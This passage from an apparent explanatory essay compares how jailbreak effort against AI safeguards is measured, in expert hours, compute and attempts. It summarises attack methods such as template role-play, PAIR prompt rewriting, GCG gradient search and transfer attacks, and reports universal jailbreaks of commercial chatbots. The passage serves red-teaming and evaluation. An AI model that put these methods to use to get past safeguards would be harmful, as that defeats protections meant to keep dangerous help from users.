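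Later results are no easier to compare. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is probably the test described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, in which a universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. The earlier seven-hour figure came from a biology test, so comparing the two doesn't show whether safeguards have improved.

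It is also unclear whose hours these are. When The New York Times watched the team attack another system, four experts worked together, and an algorithm sent thousands of prompts after their own requests failed. The attack on OpenAI's chatbot would have taken 24 expert hours if four people had worked for the full six hours, but it might have taken only two or three if it was mostly automated. Automated search can also make such estimates outdated. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

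### Risk-compute curves

When programs search for attacks, computation is a more natural unit of effort than expert hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card says the company used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia's A100 chips, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That is about a month on a thousand chips. An attacker may need far more or far less computation than OpenAI used.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate what an attacker needs. They count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a model performs, because the count doesn't depend on which chip runs the model. For a model with N parameters that processes L tokens (pieces of text),

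operations ≈ 2 × N × L

A model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 trillion operations, or 2 TFLOPs, to write 250 tokens. The researchers add up the operations of the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

They ran three attacks on 200 harmful requests, with at most ten queries for each:

- **JailBroken** wraps the request in one of eight fixed templates, such as a role-play.
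- **PAIR** has a second model rewrite the prompt after seeing the target's last answer.
- **GCG**, the gradient search from the earlier comparison of attempts, tries 128 changes to a string of characters at every step. It needs access to the model's internals.

A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request. Suppose an attack has succeeded on 30% of requests after 10 TFLOPs, 50% after 20, and 60% after 40, when the budget runs out. The compute to 50% risk is then 20 TFLOPs. If an attack never reaches 50%, the researchers record this figure as infinite.

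They also calculate an average efficiency, which their formula defines as the area under the curve divided by the total computation. In the example, this is 16.5/40, or 41%, which is the average height of the curve. But their results are in risk per TFLOP, so they seem to have divided by the total a second time, which would give about 1% per TFLOP in the example. A lower figure means the attacker gets less for each unit of computation.

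The most useful comparison is between Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and a version with extra safety training called SafeRL.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, original | Compute to 50% risk, SafeRL | Success within ten queries, original | Success within ten queries, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Never reached | 189.0 TFLOPs | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs | 98% | 75% |
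| JailBroken | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs | 86% | 83% |

After the safety training, breaking the model took more computation with PAIR and JailBroken but less with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because SafeRL trained on attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings of characters that look nothing like them. Average efficiency followed the same pattern, falling from 16.6 to 7.6 thousandths per TFLOP for PAIR and from 22.1 to 16.0 for JailBroken, but rising from 0.9 to 2.1 for GCG.

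So a tester who used only GCG would rank the original model as safer, while one who used only PAIR would rank SafeRL as safer. The budget can also change the ranking. Under PAIR, the original model did better at small budgets and SafeRL at larger ones.

An attacker would choose the method that needs the least computation. For both models that is JailBroken, which needs 16% more computation to break SafeRL than the original model. This improvement is real but much smaller than the PAIR result suggests, and the GCG result hardly matters to an attacker who can use templates for an eighth of the computation. The improvement also varies by subject. SafeRL's compute to 50% risk was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime, and on cybercrime the attacker got more from each TFLOP against SafeRL than against the original model.

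### What the computation figures include

Computation, like FAR.AI's dollar prices, can rise with model size even when an attack needs no more steps, because larger models take more compute to query. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, the compute GCG needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs. But the largest version has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step can take up to 15 times as much compute, and the number of steps may have risen as little as 1.3-fold. For JailBroken, the compute rose only 2.8-fold.

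The judge's computation also counts as attacker effort, although attackers could read the answers themselves. The judge in these tests has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per answer, which takes 32 TFLOPs by the formula. The 4-billion-parameter target needs about 2 TFLOPs to write the answer. A tester could therefore make every model look more robust by choosing a bigger judge.

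The published totals don't quite follow the formula, either. JailBroken supposedly reached 50% on Qwen3-4B after 21.2 TFLOPs, which is less computation than it takes to judge one answer. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the totals.

An attacker can also do the heavy computation on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG on a model with half a billion parameters and sent the resulting strings to one with 8 billion. The success rate levelled off at 15% of requests, so more computation on the small model would have gained little. All of the tested models are small, and none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence. The researchers expect adaptive attacks to need less computation.

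### Predicting the attempts needed

Budget@τ applies the same idea to attempts. It is the number of attempts per goal that an attacker is predicted to need to achieve a chosen share τ of the goals. Feng and colleagues derive it from their curve for repeated attempts, on which the share of surviving goals shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If a tester has made n attempts at each goal, then

Budget@τ = n × [(1 − success rate after n attempts) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

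Suppose that 60% of goals have fallen after 100 attempts, and a buyer wants to know when 90% will fall. The share of survivors has to shrink from 40% to 10%, a factor of 4. If α is 0.4, the answer is 100 × 4^2.5, or 3,200 attempts. If α is 0.1, it is 100 × 4^10, or about 105 million. (The paper's commentary has this backwards and associates a small α with small budgets.)

This method is appealing because it lets a tester report how long a system would hold out without running millions of attempts. But because 1/α is an exponent, small errors in α cause large errors in the predicted budget. If the true α were 0.12 instead of 0.1, the budget would be about 10 million, a tenth of the prediction.

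Feng and colleagues compared three predictions for a 95% success rate with the true numbers, after measuring 200 attempts per goal.

| Attack and target | Predicted attempts | True attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random text changes, Llama 3.1 8B | 466 | 484 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 382 | 320 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1 mini | 197 | 223 |

These predictions are good, but none extends far beyond the measured data. The most distant target was 484 attempts, 2.4 times the 200 the researchers had already made, and the third prediction was below 200. The table is no evidence that the method works at ten or a thousand times the measured number of attempts.

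The assumed curve may not hold at that distance. It passed a statistical check in only 9 of 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. It also assumes that every goal can eventually be achieved. If a filter makes 8% of goals impossible, the attacker can never reach 95% success, but the formula still gives a number. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the curve that allows for unbreakable goals, but a tester would have to estimate the share of such goals from attacks that have failed so far but might later succeed.

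Their method underestimates success rates more often than it overestimates them. When it underestimates them, the predicted budget is too high and the system looks more robust than it is.

### Whether cost counts as security

Nasr and colleagues accept that many real systems are safe only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't consider a defence safe if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day.

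Each extra bit in an ideal cipher's key doubles the work factor, so a 40-fold increase in attacker effort equals between five and six extra bits. A cipher designer who adds 128 bits can ignore faster computers for a long time, whereas a better published attack can erase the whole gain from AI safeguards that add only six.

Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers have limited budgets and expect a return. They argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the attacker gains, so the defender should aim to make the cheapest attack too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness.

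The reply works best when the attacker has to repeat the work for each victim. Breaking one encryption key usually doesn't help break the next, but a universal jailbreak works for everyone who has it until the developer blocks it. If seven hours of expert time cost $1,400 and a thousand people used the result, the cost would be $1.40 per person, which would deter very few of them. How many people can use the jailbreak depends on how quickly the developer finds and blocks it, which neither expert hours nor TFLOPs measure. The developer of an open-weight model can't block it at all.

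Deterrence also depends on the attacker's motive. A fraudster will give up if the attack costs more than the likely takings, but someone who wants to build a biological weapon isn't looking for a profit. The Common Criteria manual notes that highly motivated attackers are likely to acquire whatever expertise and resources they need. Companies have put their strongest safeguards around biology, where some of the attackers are the hardest to deter by making attacks more expensive.

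The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems create an "adaptation buffer" between the moment defenders know about a dangerous capability and the moment attackers can easily use it, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. This is a good reason to value a system that takes seven hours to break over one that takes ten minutes, even though neither is secure by cryptographic standards. It justifies publishing how much effort an attack requires, but not describing a high-effort attack as impossible.

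### Which unit is hardest to game

A developer can raise some of these figures without making its agent more resistant.

| Unit | How the figure can rise without more resistance |
|---|---|
| Dollars | The developer raises its prices |
| Computation | The developer uses a larger model, or the tester uses a larger judge |
| Expert hours | The system answers more slowly, or the tester is less experienced |
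| Attempts | The tester counts each message as an attempt instead of each conversation |

Computation has a practical problem too. Outsiders can't calculate it for most commercial models because they don't know how many parameters those models have. They would have to rely on the developers' figures.

Expert hours are hard to check or repeat. An expert who has broken a system once already knows how to do it, so a second test needs a new person, who may be faster or slower. Davies also says his team has responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks, so seven hours of its work in 2026 may be a stronger attack than seven hours in 2025. A developer that hires its own testers could also choose people who are unlikely to succeed.

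Attempts are the hardest unit for a developer to inflate. Prices, model size and slow answers do not affect the count, and the tester can define an attempt in advance. A system that refused half of all requests at random would roughly double the attempts needed, but it would also refuse half of ordinary users' requests, which a test without an attacker would reveal.

A count of attempts weights them all equally, even though FAR.AI's expert needed far fewer than its random search did. The count therefore means little without a description of who or what made the attempts.

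An outside tester could measure both expert hours and computation by having several experts attack the same system separately and logging every attempt, every automated query and the time each person spent. Experts who found nothing should stay in the results, with their hours recorded as the minimum time they would have needed to succeed, because leaving them out would make the system look easier to break than it is.
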